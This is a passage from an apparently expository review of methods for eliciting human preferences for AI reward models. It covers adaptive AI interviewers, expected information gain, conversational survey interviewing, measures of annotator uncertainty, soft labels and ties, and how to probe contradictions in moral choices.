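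This score rewards overconfidence. If a participant says yes to 70% of a certain kind of case, a model that correctly answers 0.7 will average 0.58, while one that answers 1.0 will average 0.70. Some of the improvement could therefore come from GPT-4 giving more extreme probabilities after reading a transcript. Li and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on whether the model gives higher probabilities to cases that got a yes than to cases that got a no. The general pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller and noisier, particularly for open questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's probabilities were hard to compare across cases.

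On the main score, all three kinds of question significantly improved GPT-4's predictions for articles and bread, but only questions about edge cases did so for email addresses. The comparison is with GPT-4's guesses about a person it has no information on, which is a different test from the majority baseline. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than labelling, especially with open questions, so a few sentences about someone's interests apparently helped GPT-4 more than five minutes of that person marking articles.

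The comparison with written paragraphs was closer. GATE did better in most cases, and yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains. But for bread, the only moral topic, no advantage was statistically significant. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers call their moral task very simplistic. Still, GATE does not show that adaptive questions are a better way to learn about people's values than asking them to write down what they think.

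The experiment suggests why questions might help. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Participants who wrote about articles gave themselves 5.3 out of 7 for how well they had covered their preferences, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People don't think of every case that matters to them, and an interviewer can bring up some of the missing ones. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and edge cases and yes-or-no questions tended to be easier.

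Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what participants thought. For each test case, they compared the share of yes answers between people who had used GATE and people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is some evidence that the chatbot didn't push everyone in the same direction, but individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in a group's average. Both groups had also just put their preferences into words, so the comparison can't show whether doing so changes people's minds.

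### Choosing the question with the highest expected information gain

GATE prompts the language model to generate the most informative question, but the model doesn't calculate how informative any question would be. An interviewer can calculate this if it has a list of hypotheses about the participant and knows how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. The best question has the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

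Uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to one bit, and a yes-or-no answer with probability p of being yes has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected information gain of a question is then

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true hypothesis were known.

Suppose an interviewer considers it equally likely that a participant thinks people in distress need comfort first or practical help first. The interviewer could ask, "If a friend failed an exam, would you wait a day before suggesting a plan?" A participant who puts comfort first would say yes with probability 0.9, and one who puts practical help first would say yes with probability 0.2. The overall probability of a yes is 0.55, so the uncertainty about the answer is 0.99 bits. If the interviewer already knew the participant's view, the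 uncertainty would be 0.47 bits for comfort first and 0.72 bits for practical help first, or 0.60 bits on average. The question's expected information gain is therefore about 0.40 bits.

Another possible question is "Do you often ask friends for advice?" The chance of a yes is 0.6 if "comfort first" is true and 0.5 if it is false. The overall chance is again 0.55, so the interviewer is as unsure of the answer as with the question about the exam. But knowing whether the hypothesis is true would hardly help to predict the answer, and the expected information gain is less than 0.01 bits. A yes to the question about the exam raises the probability of "comfort first" from 50% to 82%, and a no lowers it to 11%. For the question about advice, a yes raises it to only 55% and a no lowers it to only 44%. An interviewer who chose questions only by how unsure they were of the answer would rate the two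 questions equally.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called OPEN that uses this calculation. First, a language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The program then creates a set of imaginary participants, called personas, each of which is a hypothesis about the real participant. Each persona has a positive or negative weight for every feature, and the weights vary more for the features ranked as important.

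Every question is a choice between two options with two features each. Ten features make 45 possible options and 990 possible comparisons, and OPEN picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. The language model turns the comparison into an ordinary question with an example article for each option. After the participant chooses, OPEN uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how likely each persona was to make the same choice. If the participant picks option A, a persona that would choose A 75% of the time counts three times as much as one that would choose it 25% of the time. OPEN then draws new personas according to these weights and chooses the next question.

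The researchers tested OPEN on pairs of *New York Times* articles. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then said which article they preferred in each of 15 pairs. Each condition had between 39 and 48 participants, and methods again scored higher if they improved predictions quickly. The complete OPEN system did best. When OPEN made the predictions, comparisons chosen by expected information gain worked better than those chosen by GPT-4. Without the ordinary wording, participants had to interpret the lists of features themselves, and the predictions became much worse.

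How the answers were used mattered just as much. OPEN's calculation predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did when both used the same OPEN questions and answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. The open-ended answers evidently contained useful information, but OPEN could not use it because its calculation accepts only a choice between two options. Both this experiment and GATE used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A 2026 model might well ask better questions and draw better conclusions from the replies.

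Adaptive questioning doesn't require a free-flowing interview. OPEN's participants made pairwise choices, much like annotators in RLHF, except that each choice determined the next comparison. Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten features by importance, but those rankings predicted choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. This is partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. But the result also fits what Yao and colleagues found with their values questionnaire, which is that people's general statements about what matters to them can be a poor guide to particular decisions.

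The calculation's main drawback is that it can't discover anything outside its list of hypotheses. If the personas in the nursing example differ only in how much they value comfort and practical help, OPEN will never ask whether a participant is worried about the user's safety. An open question such as "What else would you want to know about this person?" could reveal that worry, but nobody can list all the possible replies to calculate its expected gain. An interview could reasonably begin with open questions to find out what matters to people and then use selected comparisons to find out how much each thing matters, though neither experiment tested this combination.

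### Letting the interviewer explain the question

A follow-up can also correct a misunderstanding of the question. The best evidence from survey research that flexible interviewing makes answers more accurate, not just longer, comes from such cases.

In a standardized interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If the participant asks what a word means, the interviewer may only repeat the question or offer another neutral prompt. In a conversational interview, the interviewer may explain the question in whatever way helps the participant understand it as intended. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes a laboratory experiment comparing the two, which Conrad and Schober published in full in 1997. Professional interviewers conducted 43 telephone interviews using 12 questions from US government surveys. Participants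 answered on behalf of fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

Half of the cases were straightforward and half were complicated. For example, participants had to say how many half bathrooms a house had. Some floor plans showed a room with a toilet and a sink, which clearly counts as one. Others showed a room with a single fixture, which doesn't count under the official definition, but few people would know that. In straightforward cases, participants were right 97% of the time in standardized interviews and 98% in conversational ones. In complicated cases, those figures were 28% and 87%.

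Interviewers seldom misled participants. They gave some inaccurate information in 7% of the cases where they explained something, and participants still answered more than half of those correctly. In complicated cases, interviewers explained something 90% of the time, more often on their own initiative (51%) than because the participant had asked (39%). People often don't realise that they have misunderstood a question, so an AI interviewer that waits for them to ask will miss many misunderstandings. Conversational interviews were more accurate but took longer, with a median of 11.5 minutes compared with 3.4 minutes for standardized ones.

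Real households gave similar results. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) asked people from a national sample the same factual questions twice. The first interview was standardized for everyone, and the second was conversational for half of them. According to Conrad's summary in *Conversational Interviewing*, this half changed their answers more often and gave reasons closer to the official definitions. Conrad and Schober concluded that pretesting and rewording alone could not easily prevent such misunderstandings. This may help explain why the definition of financial knowledge in the study by Lenzner and colleagues had so little effect. Everyone received the same written definition, while an interviewer can explain the part that a particular person has misunderstood.

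In a national face-to-face survey, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found that conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially increasing the differences between interviewers (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*). This addresses the objection that flexible interviewers might each influence answers in their own way, making the results depend on who conducts the interview.

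For AI training, these experiments support explaining what a rating question means. If a developer wants "helpful" to cover both practical use and emotional support, an AI interviewer can say so when an annotator seems to be considering only one. The experiments offer less support for explaining questions in interviews about values. Official definitions settle what counts as a half bathroom, but not how much weight a participant should give to kindness. An interviewer who explains what honesty requires may be replacing the participant's view with the developer's, and the answer can't be checked against a record such as a floor plan.

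### What AI interviewers get people to say

People are willing to talk to AI interviewers at length. Chopra and Haaland recruited 395 Americans for their interviews about not owning shares, which averaged about 30 minutes. More than 95% answered all the questions, though they would have been paid anyway. They wrote about 40 words per answer and didn't write less as the interview went on. Afterwards, 82% rated the experience positive, and 53% said they would prefer an AI interviewer to a human one. These people had all chosen to take online surveys for money, so others might be less patient.

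*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on what participants say. In December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,243 people to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. One version had only multiple-choice questions. Another added a fixed follow-up asking participants why they held their position. The other three used an AI interviewer before the multiple-choice questions, after them or instead of them. The interviewer's instructions allowed up to three follow-ups per issue, but it sometimes asked more.

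Compared with the fixed follow-up, the AI interviewer led people to write about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, more than twice as many as before. They also gave more separate reasons, by 0.75 on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs, so the extra words were not just padding. Satisfaction was at most slightly lower, even though the median time rose from under 7 minutes with multiple-choice questions alone to 14.5 minutes when the AI interview came first.

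It isn't clear how much of this came from adapting the questions. The AI interviewer asked several questions and the fixed version only one, and people usually say more when asked more questions. A fairer comparison would ask everyone the same number of questions but adapt them for only some people. Chopra and Haaland (2025), in the trial registration of *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, describe a similar comparison in which 384 people answered six fixed open questions that followed the topics of the AI interviews. According to the registration, AI interviews do better than standard open questions because they widen the range of things researchers can measure. But they did not assign people to the two formats at random, and they collected the fixed answers more than a year after the interviews, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

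Most of these studies measure how detailed or varied the answers are. *From Prompts to Probes*, an experiment with 151 people, judged answers by their word count and variety of themes. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a web experiment with 1,800 people, answers became more detailed and informative when a chatbot asked for elaboration, but participants had a slightly worse experience. These measures don't show whether the answers are true. A participant who gives four reasons may have thought of three of them only because the interviewer kept asking.

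The chatbot in the 1,800-person experiment also sorted answers into categories during the conversation. It did this moderately well but assigned slightly too many categories because participants tended to agree with its suggestions. Some people will also agree with an AI interviewer's summary when it is wrong, so it would be safer to have them correct it in their own words or choose between two different summaries than to ask whether it is right.

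Austin and colleagues also found that interviews can change the answers they are meant to explain. They repeated the multiple-choice questions later in the survey. People who had discussed their answers with the AI interviewer were more likely to change an answer than people who had only the multiple-choice questions, by 13 percentage points for immigration and 8 for tariffs. With the fixed follow-up, the increases were 6 and 3 points, and the 3-point increase was not clearly different from zero. Answers also became slightly more extreme after the AI interview, moving away from the middle of the seven-point scale by 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs, relative to the multiple-choice version. The fixed follow-up may have had a similar effect, which would mean that giving reasons changes people's answers whoever asks.

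Even if the interviewer asked no leading questions, a changed answer might be a considered correction or a product of the conversation. Austin and colleagues say there is no clear way to tell which answer is the "true" attitude. In the half-bathroom experiment, the researchers could check the floor plan, but for attitudes the nearest substitute is what people later do. Chopra and Haaland invited their participants back in May 2024, eight or nine months after the interviews, and 266 took part in tasks with real rewards, such as deciding how much to pay for an investment course. According to the registration, the interviews predicted economic behaviour. This is better evidence of accuracy than a word count, but to credit the adaptive follow-ups, researchers would have to show that the interviews predict choices better than simpler methods.

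## Detecting uncertain answers

An interviewer has time to discuss only a few answers in depth, and the ones a participant was unsure of are often the most worth discussing. A click doesn't show which answers those are, so developers need another sign of doubt. They can ask annotators how sure they are, offer a "tie" or "don't know" option, have annotators grade the strength of each preference, record how long each choice takes, or ask the same question again later. Repeating a question takes the most patience, but it shows directly whether an answer stays the same, so developers can use it to check the other signs.

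### The same dilemmas for two weeks

In two studies, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave details such as the years of life each patient would gain, their dependents, and their past drinking or obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82. Many dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

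For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often participants went against their usual choice of patient. In the second study, this happened at most 1% of the time on the three uncontroversial pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones. In the first study, it happened 10% of the time on the only pair that really divided people. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, which is wider than the range of averages in its tables. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study answered all six pairs the same way every time.

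Two answers from the same person would conflict more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, so a developer who repeated the question once would see a changed answer about 24% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, and a developer could not have used response times to identify the unstable answers. On all three controversial pairs in the second study, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer on average (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair, for example). But this comparison pools everyone's answers, and slower participants may have changed their answers more often. The correlation between a participant's average time on a controversial pair and their stability was only −0.16, and leaving out the quickest answers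 hardly changed the average stability across all repeated pairs.

Difficulty was a better predictor, although the researchers inferred it instead of asking participants how hard a choice felt. They used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much each participant cared about each detail, and treated a pair as difficult if the two patients' scores were close. On the controversial pairs, the score gap had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the estimates included the repeated answers, so wavering on a pair brought its two scores closer together.

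The researchers also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. For a simulated participant who always followed fixed rules, agreement was about 88%, so more than half of the disagreement could come from training on so few answers. The remaining gap suggests that people weighed the details differently from day to day, though answering inconsistently when the choice was close would have the same effect.

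### Asking people how sure they are

Economists have long used stated certainty to adjust survey results. In contingent valuation, they ask people whether they would pay a given amount for something, such as protecting a wetland. More people say yes than would really pay, so economists often also ask how sure they are and count only the surest yeses. In experiments where some participants had to pay real money, this adjustment could remove the exaggeration, but it sometimes overcorrected. Stated certainty therefore helps predict what people will do.

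It is harder to decide how sure a person must be for their answer to count. *Preference uncertainty in contingent valuation* (Akter, Bennett and Akhter, 2008) found no consensus on the best way to measure uncertainty or on the cut-off at which hypothetical answers match real behaviour. Developers also can't copy the economists' correction of counting an unsure yes as a no, because an unsure preference for answer A can't be counted as a preference for B.

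Unsure people may also choose answers near the middle of a scale. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how certain they were that a decision was the best one for them. Less certain participants responded less to changes in the probabilities they were shown, so their answers bunched together. A score of 50 out of 100 might come from someone with a moderate view or from someone who didn't know what to say.

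Ties have the same problem. Lambert notes that Arena, a public website where users compare AI models, has offered a "tie" button, but a user may press it because the answers are equally good or because they can't decide. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels from −3 to +3, and zero covers both cases. Labels for the strength of a preference also don't show how certain the annotator is. An annotator can be certain that A is slightly better, or suspect that B is dangerous without being certain.

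In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how people answer when they may decline to choose. They gave two groups 15 dilemmas about which patient should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. The other group, of 62, could also say that a coin flip should decide, and did so in about 30% of their answers. That is far more than the few percent who used "don't know" in the labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite. People may find a coin flip easier to accept than "don't know" because it is still a way of deciding.

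The people who had to choose gave 83% of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. Splitting each coin flip equally between the two patients, which assumes that people who wanted to flip a coin had no leaning, gives 77%. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%. To reach 83%, about 71% of the coin flips would have to become votes for the more popular patient, so many people who would rather not choose probably do have a leaning.

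Forced choices can also make a preference look much stronger than it is. When two patients differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the one who drank less. Most people who were allowed to flip a coin instead preferred to do that. A reward model trained on the forced choices would learn a large score gap between the two patients, even though most people didn't want to act on the difference.

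### What response times add

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times take almost no effort to collect and don't interrupt anyone. The usual theory is that people gather evidence until they have enough to choose, which takes longer when the options are close in value. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard version of this theory called a drift-diffusion model. A running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the gap between the options' scores, r_A − r_B, with random noise added. The person chooses A when the total reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½.

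Under these assumptions, the probability of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The average time, in arbitrary units, is

average time = (P(A preferred to B) − ½) / (r_A − r_B).

The average response time is longest, at 0.25, when the scores are equal. For a pair on which people choose A 75% of the time, it falls to 0.228, which is only 9% shorter, so response times are a poor way to tell a mild preference from none. Between a 99% preference and a 99.9% preference, the average time falls by about a third, although the choices themselves would look almost identical. Response times are therefore most informative when people have little doubt. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found that they add information mainly for strong preferences.

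Real response times also depend on reading time, distraction and typing or clicking speed. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these problems by comparing each response time only with others from the same annotator. Their method trains the reward model to give wider score gaps to the choices an annotator made faster. On simulated data, it matched an ordinary reward model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

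Response times didn't help on real ratings of AI answers by 227 crowdworkers. The annotators had also recorded the strength of each preference and their reasons, and the researchers suspect that this obscured the time spent choosing. Using the stated strength raised the score on a standard test of reward models by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using the share of annotators who agreed on a pair raised the score by 3.0 points, but this takes four annotators per pair and measures disagreement between people, who may each have been sure of their choice.

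### Training on a 60% preference

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A but is only 60% sure. Normally, the developer records A as the winner. The loss, −ln σ(r_A − r_B), then keeps falling as the score gap widens, so training on that pair always pushes the scores further apart. A soft label records the 60% instead and splits the loss between the two answers:

loss = −0.6 ln σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 ln σ(r_B − r_A).

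This loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals 0.6, which happens when the gap r_A − r_B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the gap is already 1.10, training on the soft label narrows it, whereas training on the hard label would widen it further.

Hard labels can average out to the right gap if many people rate the same pair. But Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers typically collect only one rating per pair in large-scale RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tracked a reward model's predicted probabilities during training and found that most ended up close to 0 or 1. With soft labels, the model learned less from wrong or ambiguous ratings.

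Developers can also use strength labels to weight the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted this method because it had worked better than the plain loss or the margin used for Llama 2. Weighting gives a weak preference less influence on the scores, but the loss for that pair still falls as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. Unlike a soft label, weighting therefore doesn't set a target for the gap.

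Soft labels have had mixed results. Afsharrad and colleagues tested a scheme that turns four grades of preference into probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which correspond to score gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. They trained three language models as reward models on the same dataset and compared six ways of using the grades. On one standard test, the soft labels gave the best average result for one model and the worst for another.

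The probabilities in that scheme are guesses, since nobody checked that "slightly better" means 75%. The researchers' method learns from the data how wide a score gap each grade stands for. Its best version came first in 7 of 12 comparisons. In one test, it made 35% fewer errors than a reward model that ignored the strength of preferences, and the largest score gap in favour of the wrong answer fell from about 20 to less than 2.5. Some of this drop may come from smaller scores overall, because the method penalises large thresholds between grades.

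A developer could instead calibrate stated confidence by repeating questions. Suppose annotators say they are 80% sure of a group of answers. If they choose the same way 80% of the time, two answers to the same question should match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If only 58% match, the annotators are overconfident, and their confidence should be 70%, because 0.7² + 0.3² is 0.58. The soft label should then be 0.7, which reduces the score gap from 1.39 to 0.85. This assumes that annotators don't remember their first answers and haven't permanently changed their minds.

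A soft label can reflect each annotator's own doubt or disagreement between annotators. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels partly from annotators' own confidence, while *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses several people's ratings of each pair. Five annotators who are each 60% sure of A can produce the same label as five who are certain but split three to two in favor of A. A small gap between the scores for A and B suits the first group, but for the second it hides a disagreement that the developer may want to know about.

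Training a reward model on labels that reflect annotators' disagreement doesn't guarantee that its scores will reflect it too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on every annotator's choice separately, which gives the same average loss as a soft label based on the share of annotators who chose each answer. The gap between the two answers' scores was still similar whether annotators had disagreed or agreed.

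### Finding out why someone is unsure

A soft label records how much doubt there was but not its cause. Apart from non-attitudes, the cause may be that the annotator is nearly indifferent, finds the question unclear, lacks a fact they need, or feels torn between two things they value. In the example of the user who has failed a nursing exam, answer A gives a revision plan and answer B offers comfort first. An interviewer who learns that an annotator was only 60% sure of A could respond to each cause differently.

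| Cause of doubt | What the annotator might say | Follow-up | What to do with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | "I'd be happy with either." | "If A also included a practice test, would that settle it?" | Use a soft label or a tie |
| Unclear question | "Helpful for the exam, or for how they feel?" | "How did you understand 'helpful'?" | Explain the question and ask again |
| Missing facts | "It depends when they can retake it." | "What if the next exam is in two weeks? In six months?" | Record a choice for each case |
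| Conflict of values | "They need a plan, but it seems cold." | "What would be lost by choosing A? And by choosing B?" | Keep the reasons along with the choice |

A small score gap is clearly correct only in the first case. Suppose the annotator would choose the plan with 90% probability if the exam is in two weeks, and comfort with 90% probability if it is in six months. If they consider both dates equally likely, their overall probability of choosing the plan is 50% and the score gap is zero. Once they know the date, the gap is 2.20 in one direction or the other. A reward model trained on the soft label would learn that the choice doesn't matter, when the right choice depends on the exam date, which the AI model could ask about.

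Near-indifference and a conflict of values are easy to confuse, because in both cases the annotator may say they can't choose. Philosophers distinguish them by making one option slightly better. If the annotator was nearly indifferent, adding a practice test to the plan should lead them to choose it. Someone torn between kindness and practical help will probably still be torn, because a practice test doesn't make the plan kinder.

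In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues tried to infer people's reasons from their choices alone. They fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had sometimes chosen to flip a coin. The best fit for 29 of them was that they flipped when the patients seemed about equally deserving, and for another 22 that they flipped when both seemed highly deserving. A neural network, which doesn't identify a reason, fitted 30 people best. Conflict wasn't the best explanation for anyone's answers, but the researchers defined it very strictly, as flipping a coin unless one patient was clearly better in every respect. They also had only 20 answers per person. With so little data, asking people for their reasons seems more promising, although these experiments didn't test whether sorting doubts by cause improves the reward model.

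### Discarded doubts and misplaced confidence

Many developers discard uncertain comparisons. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta did this for Llama 3, keeping the pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better" and dropping those with similar answers. A practical reason for doing so is that translation and summarisation models performed worse when the researchers added near-ties to their training data. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the AI model on preference pairs without a separate reward model but still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which does not allow for ties.

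The problem largely disappeared with a formula that allows for ties. In one version, A wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B − α), B wins with probability σ(r_B − r_A − α), and they tie otherwise. With α = ln 3, two equally good answers tie half of the time. If A scores 1.10 higher, it wins 50% of the time, ties 40% and loses 10%. Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, and the best of them recognised 72% of near-ties under this formula. The corresponding model trained only on clear pairs recognised 33%. Models trained only on clear pairs tended to predict a near-certain winner even when two answers were almost equal.

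The researchers picked the near-ties using automatic scores, so this experiment is more about similar answers than human doubt. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had a language model label the ties because too few datasets had ties labelled by people.

Discarding doubtful answers can also remove useful information about people's values. Almost everyone in the kidney study agreed on the easy pairs, so those pairs reveal little about how participants' priorities differ. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard pairs are the most informative about where a person draws the line, even though their answers are the least stable. Discarding can also skew the dataset. If annotators who care about both kindness and practical help are unsure most often, dropping their answers leaves a dataset dominated by people who care about only one. It would be better to keep the doubtful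 pairs, give them soft labels and ask about them in interviews.

Developers can make the opposite mistake by trusting every confident answer. In the second kidney study, participants saw a window after each choice where they could confirm it or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on the controversial pairs, where they went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time over the two weeks. Clicking "continue" is a weak sign of confidence, since people who see the same window hundreds of times will probably click through it out of habit. Still, participants had confirmed most of the answers that they later changed. People may also not mention their doubts until someone asks. In the interviews described in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants voiced doubts about their kidney decisions. Developers should therefore repeat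 a random sample of all questions, including those that annotators answered quickly and said they were sure about.

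## Probing contradictions

People can also be sure of two answers that seem to contradict each other. Suppose the annotator who chose the revision plan for the user who failed a nursing exam then chooses the comforting reply for a user who failed a driving test. The annotator may be sure of both choices, so asking about confidence or repeating the questions would not reveal the apparent contradiction. An interviewer can show the annotator both answers and ask why they differ. The annotator may have misread a reply, changed their mind, or followed a rule that the choices alone don't show, for instance that a plan helps most when there is a deadline.

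### How to raise a contradiction

The interviewer first has to decide what counts as a contradiction. Economists have some widely accepted rules for this, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. But there is no such rule for deciding whether a failed nursing exam and a failed driving test call for the same kind of reply. When two value judgments seem to contradict each other, the interviewer is usually guessing that the cases are alike, and the participant may know of a relevant difference.

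The interviewer then shows the participant both original answers, without hinting that either is wrong. Even a small word can give that hint. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed students pairs of their inconsistent investment choices and told them they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The researchers later decided that "but" suggested a mistake and recommended "and". For the annotator, the probe could be: "You chose the plan for the nursing exam, and you chose the comforting reply for the driving test. Does anything about the two cases make the difference?" As with other probes, the interviewer shouldn't suggest an answer.

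The participant should be free to change either answer, change both or keep both. Benjamin and colleagues offered students all these options. They also asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that were consistent, so that students couldn't take the question as a sign that they had made a mistake. An interviewer can do the same by sometimes asking about two answers that agree.

If the participant revises an answer, the developer should store the original, the revision and the reason separately. Otherwise nobody can check later which answer the participant stands by.

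### Rules that look like contradictions

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes interviews with 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined being on a hospital committee, named the features of patients that should count, and judged three pairs of patients while explaining their reasoning. For the first pair, the interviewers created a conflict between two features the participant had named. For example, someone who had mentioned dependents and waiting time might have to choose between a patient with three dependents who had waited one year and a patient with no dependents who had waited seven years. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers.

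Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. A model trained on choices alone could easily treat choices based on such rules as careless, because the same person would seem to care about dependents in one pair of patients and ignore them in the next.

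Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependents should matter. Another had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, but later used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

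Participants' comments on particular pairs were more revealing than their general descriptions of how they decided. When the interviewers showed them five decision strategies, many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. This is a reason to probe two concrete answers instead of asking for a general rule.

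People described non-linear rules in the interviews, but the study does not show that they follow them. Three pairs per person are too few to test this, and the researchers did not check whether the rules predicted further choices. The interviewers may also have prompted one of the rules by telling everyone that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Participants often used that figure to decide when waiting time should start to count.

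### A threshold in two choices

To see how a linear model handles a threshold, suppose a participant judges two pairs of patients who differ only in how much they drink and how many years of life they would gain from the kidney.

| Pair | Lighter drinker | Heavier drinker | Participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 drinks a day, gains 10 years | 2 drinks a day, gains 11 years | Heavier drinker |
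| 2 | 2 drinks a day, gains 10 years | 4 drinks a day, gains 11 years | Lighter drinker |

A linear model gives each patient the score

r = a × years gained − b × drinks a day.

In both pairs, the heavier drinker gains one more year and has two more drinks, so the score gap is a − 2b. Whatever the values of a and b, the model must score the heavier drinker higher in both pairs or in neither. If it is trained on these two choices using the Bradley–Terry model, it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, as though the participant had been guessing.

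The interviewer might say, "Both times, one patient had two more drinks a day and would gain one more year. Does anything separate the two cases?" The participant might answer, "Two drinks is just a couple of beers after work. Someone on four could ruin the new kidney as well." Apparently only drinks beyond the second count, so the score should be

r = a × years gained − b × (drinks a day beyond two).

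The heavier drinker's score is now higher by *a* in the first pair and by *a* − 2*b* in the second. If *a* and *b* are both 1.10, the gaps are 1.10 and −1.10, and the model gives a 75% chance to each of the participant's choices.

The interviewer should still check that the participant follows this rule, and the two choices don't show exactly where the threshold lies. A new pair that includes a patient who has three drinks a day would help test the rule and narrow down the threshold. A developer could also find the threshold without an interview, by collecting choices about patients with every level of drinking and fitting a curve, but this takes many more answers, especially if each participant has a different threshold for each feature.

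Some rules can't be turned into scores. One participant in the kidney interviews put years of life first and considered dependents only if the patients were close on years. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than three years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 12 years and has one, and C would gain 14 years and has none. The participant chooses A over B and B over C because of the dependents, but C over A because four years isn't close. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The choices still conflict even when the interviewer understands the rule behind them, so the interviewer has to ask whether the participant wants to give one up.

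### How often people revise

Economists have tested what people do when they see such conflicts in their own answers. Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell University students the same hypothetical choices about investing for retirement in several formats. For instance, students might see an investment as a two-stage gamble and later see the same investment as a single list of outcomes with their overall probabilities. Their choices differed between these two formats about a quarter of the time. The students then had several chances to reconsider their inconsistent answers, and 237 of them repeated the whole experiment two to four weeks later.

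These 237 students started with a median of six inconsistencies and ended the second session with one. They were even more willing to resolve circular preferences like the one about the three patients, and did so in 72.9% of cases by ranking the options. Their revisions tended to favour the riskier investment. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute this to fewer errors rather than a greater taste for risk.

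One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. This accounted for 13.9% of the possible conflicts at the start and 14.2% at the end. Under the standard theory, the rejected option should make no difference, but some of these students may have thought it did. As with the participant who treats two drinks and four drinks differently, what looks like an error may follow from something the theory leaves out.

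In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six standard rules to choose between gambles for them. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A over C. Participants then chose between gambles themselves, for real money. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

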